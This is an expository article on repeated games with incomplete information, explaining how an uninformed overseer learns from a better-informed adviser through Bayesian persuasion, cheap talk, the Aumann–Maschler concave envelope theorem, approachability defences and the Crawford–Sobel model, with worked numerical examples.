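# How much a less-informed overseer can learn from a better-informed adviser in repeated games

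## The adviser, the overseer and the value of a message

A repeated game with incomplete information is a mathematical model of players who interact many times while knowing different things about their situation. The simplest case has two players, an adviser who knows a fact that affects payoffs and an overseer who must act without knowing it. For example, a broker may advise an investor, or a think tank may advise a lawmaker. The overseer tries to learn the fact from what the adviser says and does, while the adviser cares about how the overseer will use that information.

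Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began the study of these games in the 1960s. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces their work to reports written for the US Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968, and to a practical cold war worry that forces using a secret would also reveal it. Economists later found that much of the same mathematics describes an expert who speaks once to a listener, who then makes a decision.

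### The game

The state is the relevant fact, one of a finite list of possibilities such as "safe" and "unsafe". Before the first round, it is drawn at random with probabilities that both players know, and these probabilities are the overseer's prior. Only the adviser sees the state. In each round, the adviser sends a message or makes a visible move, the overseer picks an action, and both earn payoffs that depend on the state and on what they did.

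Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* sets out Aumann and Maschler's standard model in full. The two players move at the same time and then see each other's moves, but nobody announces the payoffs. An overseer who could see his own payoffs might work out the state from them without help. Both players are patient and care about their average payoff over many rounds.

### How a message moves a belief

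The adviser may choose messages at random, with odds that depend on the state. Write x(s | k) for the probability that he sends message s when the state is k. Averaging over the states gives the overall probability of the message:

weight(s) = sum over k of prior(k) × x(s | k)

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the overseer's probability for state k after message s:

posterior(k | s) = prior(k) × x(s | k) / weight(s)

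Suppose the state is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The adviser says "green" with probability 3/4 when the state is safe and 1/4 when it is unsafe, and otherwise says "red". Hearing "green" raises the overseer's probability that the state is safe from 1/2 to 3/4, and hearing "red" lowers it to 1/4. The adviser sends each message half the time, so the two posteriors average to the prior of 1/2.

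This holds for any rule the adviser might use. If we multiply each posterior by the weight of its message and add the results, the weights cancel. The x(s | k) for a given state sum to 1 because the adviser always sends some message, so the total equals the prior. The adviser therefore cannot raise the overseer's average confidence that the state is safe. If one message raises that confidence, the others must offset the increase on average. Over many rounds with a fixed state, the overseer's belief is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its present value.

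Renault notes that the overseer can compute these beliefs only if he knows the adviser's strategy. In an equilibrium he does, by definition. An overseer who is wrong about the strategy will also be wrong about what the messages mean, and the averaging argument does not prevent this.

The converse is the more surprising half. Pick any finite set of posteriors and any positive weights, subject only to the condition that the weighted average of the posteriors equals the prior. Some rule for sending messages then produces exactly those posteriors with exactly those weights. This is the splitting lemma, and the proof consists of writing the rule down:

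x(s | k) = weight(s) × posterior(k | s) / prior(k)

For a given state k, these numbers sum to 1 over the messages, because the weighted posteriors sum to the prior. They are therefore genuine probabilities. The overall probability of message s is the sum over k of prior(k) × x(s | k), which reduces to weight(s). Putting both into Bayes' rule returns posterior(k | s), as desired. (A state with prior probability zero never occurs, so the rule there can be anything.)

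The splits need not be even. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same construction for a prosecutor who faces a judge. The judge thinks a defendant guilty with probability 0.3 and wants the correct verdict, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. His best investigation splits the prior of 0.3 into a posterior of 0.5, with weight 0.6, and a posterior of 0, with weight 0.4. The formula then implies that a guilty defendant always gets the result "guilty" and an innocent one gets it with probability 3/7. Although the judge reasons correctly and knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, she convicts 60% of all defendants.

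### Bits and payoffs

The value of information, one of two common measures of what the overseer has learned, is his expected payoff with the messages minus his expected payoff without them. It depends on the decision he faces. It cannot be negative if he reads the messages correctly and faces a single decision, since he could always ignore them.

Mutual information makes no reference to a decision. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

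H = − sum over k of p(k) × log₂ p(k)

Entropy measures the overseer's uncertainty. It is 0 when the overseer is certain of the state and 1 bit when the overseer thinks two states are equally likely. Mutual information is the average fall in this uncertainty, calculated as the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors.

The two measures differ even in a simple case. Suppose the overseer only has to guess which of two equally likely states is true, and the adviser's messages move his belief in one of them to either 3/4 or 1/4. His rate of correct guesses rises from 50% to 75%, half of the improvement that full knowledge would bring. But the entropy of a 3/4 belief is about 0.81 bits, so the messages carried only about 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of the one bit he could have learned.

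In the prosecutor's case, by contrast, the investigation reduces the judge's uncertainty by about 0.28 bits, more than in the guessing problem, but doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. Without an investigation, she acquits everybody and is right 70% of the time. With it, she acquits 40% of defendants, always correctly, and convicts 60%, correctly in half the cases, so she is still right 70% of the time.

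Information has value only when it moves a belief past the point at which another action becomes better. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give the example of a decision that switches at a belief of 0.5. News that moves a belief from 0.49 to 0.9 is valuable, but news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing, because the decision maker would have done the same thing without it. They also identify problems in which the value of information exactly equals the fall in entropy. In one such problem, credited to Kelly (1956), the decision maker reports a probability for each state, and his score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to the true one. Few overseers face a problem like that, so the number of bits an overseer learns is a poor guide to how well he is doing.

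### Deploy, block or review

In a small example of the conflict between adviser and overseer, the state is safe or unsafe, each with probability 1/2, and the overseer can deploy, block or review.

| Overseer's action | Overseer's payoff if safe | Overseer's payoff if unsafe | Adviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Block | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Review | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

The structure comes from *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020), in which a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one reform is good, and the think tank prefers either reform to the status quo. In an earlier version (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2017), the lawmaker's payoff is 1 for a good reform, −3 for a bad one and 0 for the status quo. Dividing these payoffs by 4 and adding 3/4 gives the overseer's payoffs in the table without changing any of his choices.

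Let q be the overseer's probability that the state is safe. Deploying earns him q on average, blocking earns 1 − q, and reviewing earns 3/4. He is willing to deploy if q is at least 3/4 and to block if q is at most 1/4, and he reviews in between. With no information, he reviews and earns 3/4. With full information, he deploys when the state is safe, blocks when it is not, and earns 1. The adviser's information is therefore worth at most 1/4 per round to the overseer.

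In both states, the adviser prefers deploy to block and block to review. He and the overseer disagree about what to do when the state is unsafe, but their interests are not completely opposed. An overseer who learns nothing chooses review, the adviser's worst outcome, so the adviser has a reason to want the overseer to learn something.

The messages that took the guesser from 50% to 75% are worthless to this overseer. At a belief of 3/4 he can deploy, but he expects 3/4 from doing so, which is what review would have paid him. More generally, suppose the message is a plain "safe" or "unsafe" that is right with the same probability in either state:

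| Chance that the message is right | Bits carried | Gain for the guesser | Gain for the overseer who can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last column stays at zero up to 0.75 and then rises. An overseer with a decent fallback, such as review, may therefore gain nothing from a slightly informative adviser. Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information need not be the most valuable, unlike the first units of most goods. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that this also depends on how one measures the amount of information.

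### Talk, with and without commitment

We have not yet considered whether the adviser would want to follow the rule that generates his messages. Researchers usually make one of two assumptions about this.

Under cheap talk the adviser can say anything at any time. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes such talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. In an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, the overseer's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the adviser's actual rule for choosing messages, the overseer's action is best for him given those beliefs, and every message the adviser sends is best for the adviser given how the overseer will respond. Commitment removes the third condition. The adviser announces his rule before he sees the state and must follow it even when the state makes him regret it.

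In the deploy example, suppose the overseer believes every report. When the state is unsafe, the adviser gets 1 if he admits it, because the overseer blocks, and 2 if he says "safe". He will therefore say "safe" whatever the state, so his report will carry no information and a rational overseer will go back to review. The adviser then earns 0 and the overseer 3/4. Both would earn more if the adviser could commit to honest reports, with the adviser averaging 1.5 and the overseer earning 1.

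This bad outcome is a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the overseer ignores them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap-talk game has one. If the overseer ignores all messages, the adviser loses nothing by talking at random, and if the adviser talks at random, the overseer is right to ignore him. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, babbling is all that cheap talk can achieve. In other games, equilibria with informative messages may also exist. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient results and the view that nobody should ever believe it, and complain that economists tend to assume one or the other.

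An informative rival must satisfy a demanding condition. In the "green" and "red" rule above, the adviser sends both words in both states. Without commitment, he will do this only if the two words bring him the same expected payoff in each state; otherwise he would send only the better one. Forges stresses this indifference as the main difference between strategic advice and Bayesian persuasion, the name for the model with commitment. The splitting lemma gives all the beliefs that messages could produce, but indifference rules out most of them.

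Kamenica and Gentzkow regard Aumann and Maschler's repeated game as mathematically analogous to their own model, partly because they read Nash equilibrium as implicitly allowing for commitment. Forges doubts that it does, and her objection seems right. The informed player in the repeated game already knows the state when he chooses his strategy, so in equilibrium he must not want to act as he would have in another state. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, by contrast, chooses his investigation without knowing the truth and is legally required to report whatever it finds.

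Real advisers often fall somewhere between full commitment and cheap talk. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the adviser chooses which experiments to run and may hide their outcomes, but each outcome he discloses carries a label showing which experiment produced it. Under general conditions, he can do as well as with full commitment, provided that he can always run at least one experiment and that the overseer has a punishing response, one the adviser never prefers to the actions he hopes for. Review would serve as such a response in the deploy example. But this result depends heavily on the labels, which cheap talk lacks.

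### A state that moves, and moves that speak

If the state is fixed, the overseer needs to learn the adviser's secret only once. Full disclosure in the first round of the deploy game would be worth 1/4 in every round from then on. The adviser also loses his influence over the overseer once he has disclosed everything.

When the state changes over time, the adviser keeps gaining new private information. The usual model is a Markov chain, in which the odds for the next state depend only on the present one; *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) credits Renault with bringing it into Aumann and Maschler's game. Because the state may change between messages, the overseer's belief drifts even when he hears nothing. Suppose the state flips between safe and unsafe with probability 1/10 each round, and the overseer ends today believing it is safe with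 probability 3/4. Before he hears anything tomorrow, his belief is 3/4 × 9/10 + 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.7, and tomorrow's posteriors must average to 0.7. Without further messages, his belief moves back towards 1/2. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) extends the splitting lemma to this setting, where the informed player can steer beliefs along any path whose average movement matches the drift.

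The adviser may also reveal the state through his moves. In one of Renault's examples, the informed player has two moves, Top and Bottom. He picks Top with probability 3/4 in the first state and 1/4 in the second, then repeats his pick for ever. His opponent sees the first move and assigns probability 3/4 or 1/4 to the first state, as if he had heard "green" or "red". The later moves teach him nothing more. Unlike talk, moves affect payoffs. A player who profits from knowing the state must act differently in different states, and an observant opponent will notice, so the informed player can keep the secret completely only by acting as if he did not know it.

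In a very long game, the difference between moves and messages matters less, because a few opening moves barely affect the average payoff. A hundred rounds out of a million can shift the average by at most one ten-thousandth of the range of payoffs, so the adviser can use its moves in those rounds as messages. An impatient adviser, or one who expects only a few rounds, can't disregard the payoffs from its opening moves.

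The central results depend on different combinations of these features. The concave envelope theorem, which fixes how much an informed opponent can earn in the long run, needs a fixed state, visible moves and a very long horizon; in a short game he may earn more. When interests partly agree and the state stays fixed, the outcome depends heavily on whether the adviser can commit. If the state changes, a record of past messages can partly replace commitment. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2010), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, find under mild assumptions that either only babbling equilibria exist or, after a slight change to the game, the players can reach every equilibrium payoff with an adviser who tells the truth in most rounds. By contrast, Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, find that a long-lived adviser who meets a succession of short-lived overseers can match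 the best commitment payoff only if the best committed rule is itself "honest". A narrow channel restricts the splitting directly. In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017), the adviser chooses posteriors subject to a cap on the information they carry. The cap depends on the channel's capacity, the largest number of bits it can carry reliably per use.

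## Opposed interests: how much an informed opponent gives away

The adviser in the deploy example disliked review, so he had a reason to inform the overseer. In a zero-sum game, an adviser has no such reason and his talk is worthless, so the overseer can learn only by watching his moves.

Aumann and Maschler, with contributions from Richard Stearns, studied this problem for the disarmament agency. Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values*, describes the goal of their work as a theory of repeated disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. In each round of the standard model, the adviser picks a row of a payoff table and the overseer picks a column.

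### Playing as if the secret did not exist

Renault works through three small games of this kind, one of which fits a simple story. Something valuable is at one of two sites, north or south, and only the adviser knows which. Each round, the adviser raids one site while the overseer guards one. The adviser earns 1 if he raids the valuable site while the overseer guards the other, and 0 otherwise. Nobody counts the losses until the end.

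Suppose the two sites are equally likely to be the valuable one. An adviser who raids the valuable site in the first round earns 1/2 on average in that round. If the overseer knows that this is the adviser's strategy, the raid reveals which site is valuable. The overseer then guards that site forever, and the adviser earns nothing more.

The adviser could instead act as if he knew no more than the overseer. His moves would then carry no information, and the two would in effect play an average game, in which each payoff is its expected value at the overseer's belief. If p is the probability that the north site is the valuable one, an unopposed raid is worth p on the north and 1 − p on the south. An adviser who raids the north with probability 1 − p earns p(1 − p) on average wherever the guard stands, and the overseer can prevent him from earning more by randomising too.

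The value of this average game, u(p), is the most the adviser can guarantee himself when he ignores what he knows. In the raid game, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at even odds.

An adviser can also use part of his secret. By splitting, he can spread the overseer's belief over any posteriors that average to the prior, and then ignore the rest of what he knows. This earns him the weighted average of u at those posteriors, and the best such average is

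cav u(p) = max over splits of the sum over s of weight(s) × u(posterior(s))

This is the concave envelope of u, the smallest concave function that lies on or above it. With two states, its graph looks like a string pulled tight over the top of u. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the repeated game is cav u(p). In every sufficiently long game, up to a small error, the adviser can guarantee himself an average of that much per round, and the overseer can keep him from getting more.

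In the raid game, u is already concave, so it equals its concave envelope and the long-run value is 1/4. The adviser does best to raid at random and never use his secret.

### Three games, three amounts of disclosure

In another of Renault's games, the adviser can never earn more than 0. In state a he loses 1 if he plays Bottom and the overseer plays Right. In state b he loses 1 if he plays Top and the overseer plays Left. All other outcomes give him 0. If he plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b, he reveals the state in the first round, but he never loses because the overseer can't use that information against him. If he ignored the state, he would earn u(p) = −p(1 − p), where p is the probability of state a, or −1/4 when the two states are equally likely. This curve is 0 at both ends and negative in between, so the lowest concave curve on or above it is 0 everywhere.

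The remaining game gives the overseer a way to hedge. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, credit the game to Shmuel Zamir. The entries are the adviser's earnings.

| Adviser's move | State a: Left | State a: Middle | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Middle | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
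| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Middle is a bet that the state is a, and Left is a bet that it is b. Right is the hedge, and an overseer who plays it loses 2 when the adviser's row fits the state and gains 2 when it does not. If the two states are equally likely, an adviser who ignores the state earns 0, because the overseer plays Right and the gains and losses cancel. Revealing the state also earns the adviser 0, because the overseer then always bets correctly.

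Suppose instead that the adviser picks one row for good, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b, as in the earlier example. Top then moves the overseer's belief in state a to 3/4. At that belief, he loses 3 per round with Left, 4 × 1/4 = 1 with Middle, and 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 with Right. Bottom moves his belief to 1/4, where by symmetry his smallest loss is also 1. The adviser therefore earns 1 per round, compared with 0 from hiding everything or revealing everything. An overseer who is nearly sure of the state can bet on it, and one who has no idea can hedge, but neither works well at a belief of 3/4. The graph of u has peaks of height 1 at 1/4 and 3/4 and falls to 0 at 0, 1/2 and 1, so the string runs flat between the peaks.

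The table below compares the three games at even odds. The last column covers the case where the overseer never sees the adviser's moves, so the adviser can fit every move to the state without revealing anything.

| Game | Adviser hides everything | Adviser reveals everything | Long-run value | Bits the overseer learns | Value if moves leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser can only lose | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
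| Raids | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Overseer can hedge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 2 |

The overseer gains nothing from what he learns in these games. Against the adviser's best strategy in the hedging game, he would lose the same average of 1 per round if he ignored the adviser's moves and always played Right. In the game where the adviser can only lose, the overseer learns the full bit, but he would win nothing with or without it.

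Yet the overseer benefits a good deal from being able to watch the adviser. Watching reduces his loss by 1/4 per round in the raid game and by 1 per round in the hedging game, because an adviser who is being watched gives up moves that would reveal the state. The number of bits the overseer receives does not measure this benefit, which is largest relative to the stakes in the raid game, where he learns nothing.

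### Does an opponent reveal nothing?

As noted earlier, a hostile adviser who can only send messages will tell the overseer nothing. This follows from the shape of u. Since the overseer alone acts, the adviser has no row to choose in the average game. The overseer picks the column with the lowest expected cost, and each column's expected cost is a straight line in p. The minimum of several straight lines is a concave function, so cav u equals u and the adviser gains nothing from moving the overseer's belief.

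Once the adviser has moves of his own, u can take other shapes. In Tomala's examples (*Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, 2021), a convex u leads to full revelation, a concave u leads to none, and a u with several humps can lead to partial revelation. The adviser reveals information because he gains more by using it than he loses by leaking it, not because he wants to help.

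How much the adviser reveals depends on the overseer's prior as well as on the shape of u. In the hedging game, an overseer who starts with a belief of 0.1 in state a will learn nothing, because u and cav u are both 0.4 there. If he starts at 0.35, the adviser does best by moving the overseer's belief to 1/4 with probability 0.8 and to 3/4 with probability 0.2, which raises the adviser's payoff from 0.6 to 1.

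Finding the best split in a larger game takes some work, because each point on the curve is the solution of a game and the search over splits is non-convex. Gilpin and Sandholm's algorithm approximates the best split to within any chosen error. For a fixed number of states, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the inverse of the error.

### Why learning must die out

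We have already seen why the adviser can secure cav u(p). Proving that he can't secure more is harder. Renault's proof starts with an overseer who knows the adviser's strategy, updates his belief after every round, and plays the best response in the average game at his current belief.

Take two states and let p(t) be the overseer's probability for state a after t rounds. His expected belief tomorrow is his belief today, so the cross term in the expected squared change drops out:

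E[(p(t+1) − p(t))²] = E[p(t+1)²] − E[p(t)²]

When we add this up over T rounds, everything cancels except the two ends, which leaves E[p(T)²] − p². A probability is never more than 1, so its square is never more than itself, and the expected value of p(T) is the prior p. Therefore:

expected sum of squared belief changes ≤ p − p² = p(1 − p)

If the overseer starts at even odds, the squared changes in the overseer's belief add up to at most 1/4 on average, however long the game lasts. A change of 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so the belief can move by 0.1 or more in at most 25 rounds on average. The adviser can choose when the belief moves but can't raise the limit.

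By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bound on squared changes implies that the average size of a belief change per round is at most √(p(1 − p)/T). For even odds (p = 1/2) and T = 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.005.

If the overseer's belief changes little, the adviser is also making little use of his secret. Suppose the overseer thinks states a and b are equally likely, and the adviser plays Top with probability 0.6 in state a and 0.4 in state b. The overseer then expects Top with probability 0.5. The true probability differs from this by 0.1 in either state, and seeing the adviser's move shifts the overseer's belief by 0.1. Renault proves that these two quantities are always equal on average. The adviser can therefore profit from knowing the state in a given round only to the extent that his move changes the overseer's belief in that round.

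This limits what he can earn. In each round he gets at most u at the current belief, plus the largest possible payoff M times the size of the belief change. Since u never exceeds cav u, and cav u is concave, the first part averages at most cav u(p). Adding the second part gives bounds on v(T), the value per round of the game with T rounds:

cav u(p) ≤ v(T) ≤ cav u(p) + M × [sum over k of √(p(k)(1 − p(k)))] / √T

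The proof assumed that the overseer knows the adviser's strategy, but in a game of fixed length he doesn't need to. By the minimax theorem, if he can secure a given payoff against every strategy when he knows it, he also has a single strategy, chosen in advance, that secures that payoff against all of them.

### What 10,000 rounds are worth

With two equally likely states, the sum in the bound is 1, so the error is at most M/√T. After 10,000 rounds, it is at most M/100. The value per round is therefore between 0.25 and 0.26 in the raid game, where M is 1, and between 1 and 1.04 in the hedging game, where M is 4. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

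The bound is much less useful for short games. In a 16-round game it allows the raider up to 1/2 per round, and he could not get more than that even in a one-round game. Renault shows that the value per round never rises as the game gets longer, so an overseer who expects only a few encounters should plan for an adviser who earns more than cav u.

The rate of 1/√T can't be improved for all games. Sandomirskiy describes a game, due to Zamir, in which u is 0 at every belief, so that everything the adviser earns comes from his secret. The payoffs in the two states are:

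| Adviser's move | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The adviser's total gain in this game grows without bound, in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. Renault gives the limiting ratio of the gain to √T, which is about 0.4 at even odds, or about 40 units over 10,000 rounds. The average gain per round still goes to zero.

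In other games it does. Sandomirskiy's main case is a market in which an insider knows whether an asset is worth 0 or 1. In each round he and another trader name prices, and the one who names the higher price buys a unit from the other at that price. If they may name any price, the insider's total profit over T rounds grows like √T, because he can always make a small profit while revealing only a little of what he knows. If prices must move in fixed steps, his total profit stays below a ceiling however long they trade, because he has to shift his price by at least one step to make any profit, and that reveals too much of what he knows.

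Sandomirskiy shows that the ceiling applies when u is 0 everywhere and the overseer has a best strategy in the average game that takes only finitely many forms as his belief varies. The adviser's total gain is then at most the number of those forms times the largest difference the state makes to any payoff. With price steps of 0.1, the insider can never gain more than 10 in total. The overseer's loss therefore depends on how gradually the adviser can reveal the secret, as well as on how valuable the secret is.

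### A defence that needs no beliefs

The minimax theorem guarantees that the overseer has a good strategy for a game of known length, but it does not show how to find one, and he will rarely know his opponent's strategy or be able to compute posteriors. David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability gives an explicit method that works for games of any length. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that this method is optimal for the overseer.

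Blackwell considered a player who receives several payoffs at once and wants to steer their averages into a target region. The overseer can treat the adviser's payoffs in the different possible states as these several payoffs. He does not know which state's payoff table is the true one, but he has seen all the moves, so he can calculate what the adviser would have earned so far under each.

In Tomala's strategy, the overseer first draws the tangent to cav u at his prior. The tangent gives a cap on the adviser's average earnings under each state, and the average of these caps, weighted by the prior, is cav u(p). After every round, the overseer calculates how much the adviser's average earnings under each state exceed the cap. He scales these excesses to sum to 1 and plays his best strategy in the average game, using them as the probabilities of the states. If no cap is exceeded, he may play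 anything.

In the raid game at even odds, the tangent is flat and both caps are 1/4. Suppose that in the first 100 rounds the adviser raided an unguarded north site 40 times and an unguarded south site 20 times. He has averaged 0.40 if the north site is the valuable one, which is 0.15 above the cap, and 0.20 if the south site is, which is below the cap. The overseer therefore guards the north. If the south average had been 0.30, the excesses would have been 0.15 and 0.05, the weights would have been 3/4 and 1/4, and the overseer would have guarded the north with probability 3/4.

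These weights measure where the overseer is exposed, not what he believes, and he may never form a view about which site is valuable. The expected overshoot above the caps still shrinks at least as fast as 2M/√T, where M now bounds the length of the vector of payoffs across states. In the raid game, this limits the adviser to 0.27 per round over 10,000 rounds, whatever strategy he uses.

The caps also protect an overseer whose prior is wrong, but the guarantee is weaker. If the north site is valuable with probability 0.9, an overseer who knew this could hold the adviser to about 0.09 per round in the long run, but one who set the caps for even odds can only be sure of holding the adviser to 0.25.

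### When the overseer sees less

The results so far assume that the overseer sees every move. Aumann and Maschler also covered the case in which he receives only a signal, which may depend on both players' moves. The theorem still holds if u is redefined to let the adviser vary his moves with the state, provided that each signal has the same probability in every state, whichever column the overseer picks. If the overseer sees nothing, every strategy meets this condition, and the adviser earns the amounts in the last column of the table of three games.

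Learning through signals can also be slower. Renault reports that when the signals do not depend directly on the state, the worst-case error is of order 1/T^(1/3) instead of 1/√T. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.05 instead of 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

A patient overseer who can't normally see what the adviser does can make up for it by inspecting occasionally, even at a loss. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, analyses what amounts to the raid game with a third option for the overseer, "inspect". He loses 2 in either state when he inspects, but he sees where the adviser went. If he guards a site instead, he sees nothing. An overseer who inspects one round in a hundred, at random, loses at most 0.02 per round by doing so, and in a longer game he can inspect even more rarely. The long-run value is p(1 − p), or 1/4 at even odds, the same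 as if he saw everything.

If a series of overseers, each serving for one round, replaces the patient overseer, none of them will accept a loss of 2 for information that only his successors can use. The adviser can then raid the valuable site undetected in every round, and he earns the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 1/2 at even odds. Each overseer acts sensibly, but together they lose twice as much as one patient overseer would.

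The short terms do no harm by themselves. Waizmann finds that when every overseer sees all past moves, the adviser earns cav u(p) against the series, as he would against a single patient opponent. (Waizmann credits Jean-Pierre Beaud and Sylvain Sorin with an earlier study of the same question, from 2000.) The result also holds with imperfect signals, as long as the overseer's action does not affect how much he can learn about the adviser's. Problems arise when someone has to give something up to get information.

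Overseers can lose just as much from gaps in their own records. In another of Waizmann's examples, the public signal in effect shows only whether the raid ran into the guard. Overseers who also know where the guard stood can work out where the raid went, and the adviser again earns 1/4. If they do not know what their predecessors did, there is an equilibrium in which he earns 1/2.

The outcome is not always unique. Waizmann gives the adviser in the inspection game a third move, which earns him 1/3 if the overseer guards either site but loses him 2 if the overseer inspects. A short-lived overseer may now have a reason of his own to inspect. At even odds, the game has one equilibrium in which overseers sometimes inspect and the adviser earns 2/7, and another in which they never inspect and he earns 1/2.

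### When the two guarantees come apart

The Aumann–Maschler theorem shows that the adviser can secure cav u and that the overseer can hold him to it. In some similar games, the most the adviser can secure is less than the least the overseer can hold him to, so no single number is the value of the game.

This can happen when the overseer has a secret too. Renault presents an example by Jean-François Mertens and Zamir in which the adviser can secure only −1/4 per round, while the overseer can't hold him below 0. Sorin and Zamir showed in 1985 that it can also happen when the adviser knows the state but is unsure of the overseer's prior. Such an adviser can't tell how much a given move will reveal.

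Players may care about more than their average payoff. An investor may also care about swings in profit, and a research programme may succeed only if breakthroughs come often enough. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) studies payoffs that depend on the whole infinite course of play but do not change if we alter any finite number of rounds. Long-run averages and many other criteria have this property. For all such payoffs, the most the adviser can secure is still cav u, and he needs to release information only once, at the start.

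Only the overseer's guarantee can fail. In one example, the players take turns choosing left or right forever, and the adviser's payoff depends on which of them keep returning to left.

| Long-run behaviour | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer plays left infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Overseer eventually stops, adviser plays left infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
| Both eventually stop | 0 | 0 |

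At even odds, cav u is 1/4. An overseer who knows the adviser's strategy can hold him to that amount, but an adviser who knows the overseer's strategy can earn at least 1/2, up to an arbitrarily small error. He plays right until he can predict with near certainty whether the overseer will keep returning to left or stop, which takes a long time. He then continues to play right, except that in state 2 he switches to left if he expects the overseer to stop. If the overseer keeps returning to left, the adviser's payoff is the average of −1 and 2, which is 1/2. If the overseer stops, it is the average of 0 and 1, which is also 1/2.

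Blackwell's method doesn't help the overseer here because the game has no round-by-round payoffs for him to tally. Castellon Koltun and colleagues instead have the overseer track his posterior and revise his play whenever it has moved far enough. This defence works only if he knows the adviser's strategy.

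## Partly shared interests and a fixed state: one message or many rounds

Most advisers want some of what their overseers want. A contractor who hopes for a bigger job than the client needs still wants the roof to hold. Such an adviser has reasons both to inform and to mislead, and the overseer can learn from what he says even when nobody can check it. How much the overseer can learn depends on whether the adviser's possible messages can be made equally attractive to him.

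### What a biased expert can say in one message

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a single message that the adviser loses nothing by sending. In the standard example, the state m is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The overseer picks a number y and loses (y − m)². The adviser loses (y − m − b)², so he always wants the overseer's number to exceed m by b, his bias.

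Exact reports cannot survive here. If the overseer believed them, the adviser would add b to every one. A vague report can survive, however. Suppose the adviser says only which of several intervals contains the state, and the overseer picks the midpoint of that interval. When the state lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between naming one and naming the other. His favourite number, the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. A little algebra turns this into a rule about lengths:

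length of the next interval = length of this interval + 4b

If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of N × L + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With a bias of 0.05, three intervals give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is small enough, but four give 1.2, which is too large. The intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. Without advice, the overseer's expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12. Advice reduces this loss by about 81%.

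| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Share of variance removed | Bits carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% | 2.55 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% | 1.40 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The adviser's reports are less precise for states further in the direction of his bias. With a bias of b = 0.05, a report that the state is low narrows it to a range 0.133 wide, while a report that it is high leaves a range four times as wide. At a bias of 1/4, his reports convey no information, even though both players still want a higher number when the state is higher.

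Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, every equilibrium of their general model has this interval form. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, including babbling. Under some further conditions, the overseer prefers the equilibrium with the most intervals, and so does the adviser before he sees the state.

### Spoiling the attractive message

In the earlier example, where the adviser gets 2 from deploy, 1 from block and 0 from review, honest reports failed because he got more from saying "safe" than "unsafe". He can fix this by making "safe" less convincing.

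Suppose the adviser always says "safe" when the state is safe, and also says it one time in three when the state is unsafe. He then says "safe" two thirds of the time overall, and hearing it leaves the overseer believing that the state is safe with probability 3/4. At that belief, the overseer is indifferent between deploying and reviewing, so he can choose by tossing a fair coin. The adviser therefore gets (2 + 0)/2 = 1 on average from saying "safe". Saying "unsafe" reveals that the state is unsafe, so the overseer blocks and the adviser again gets 1. Since the adviser is willing to send either message in either state, this is an equilibrium.

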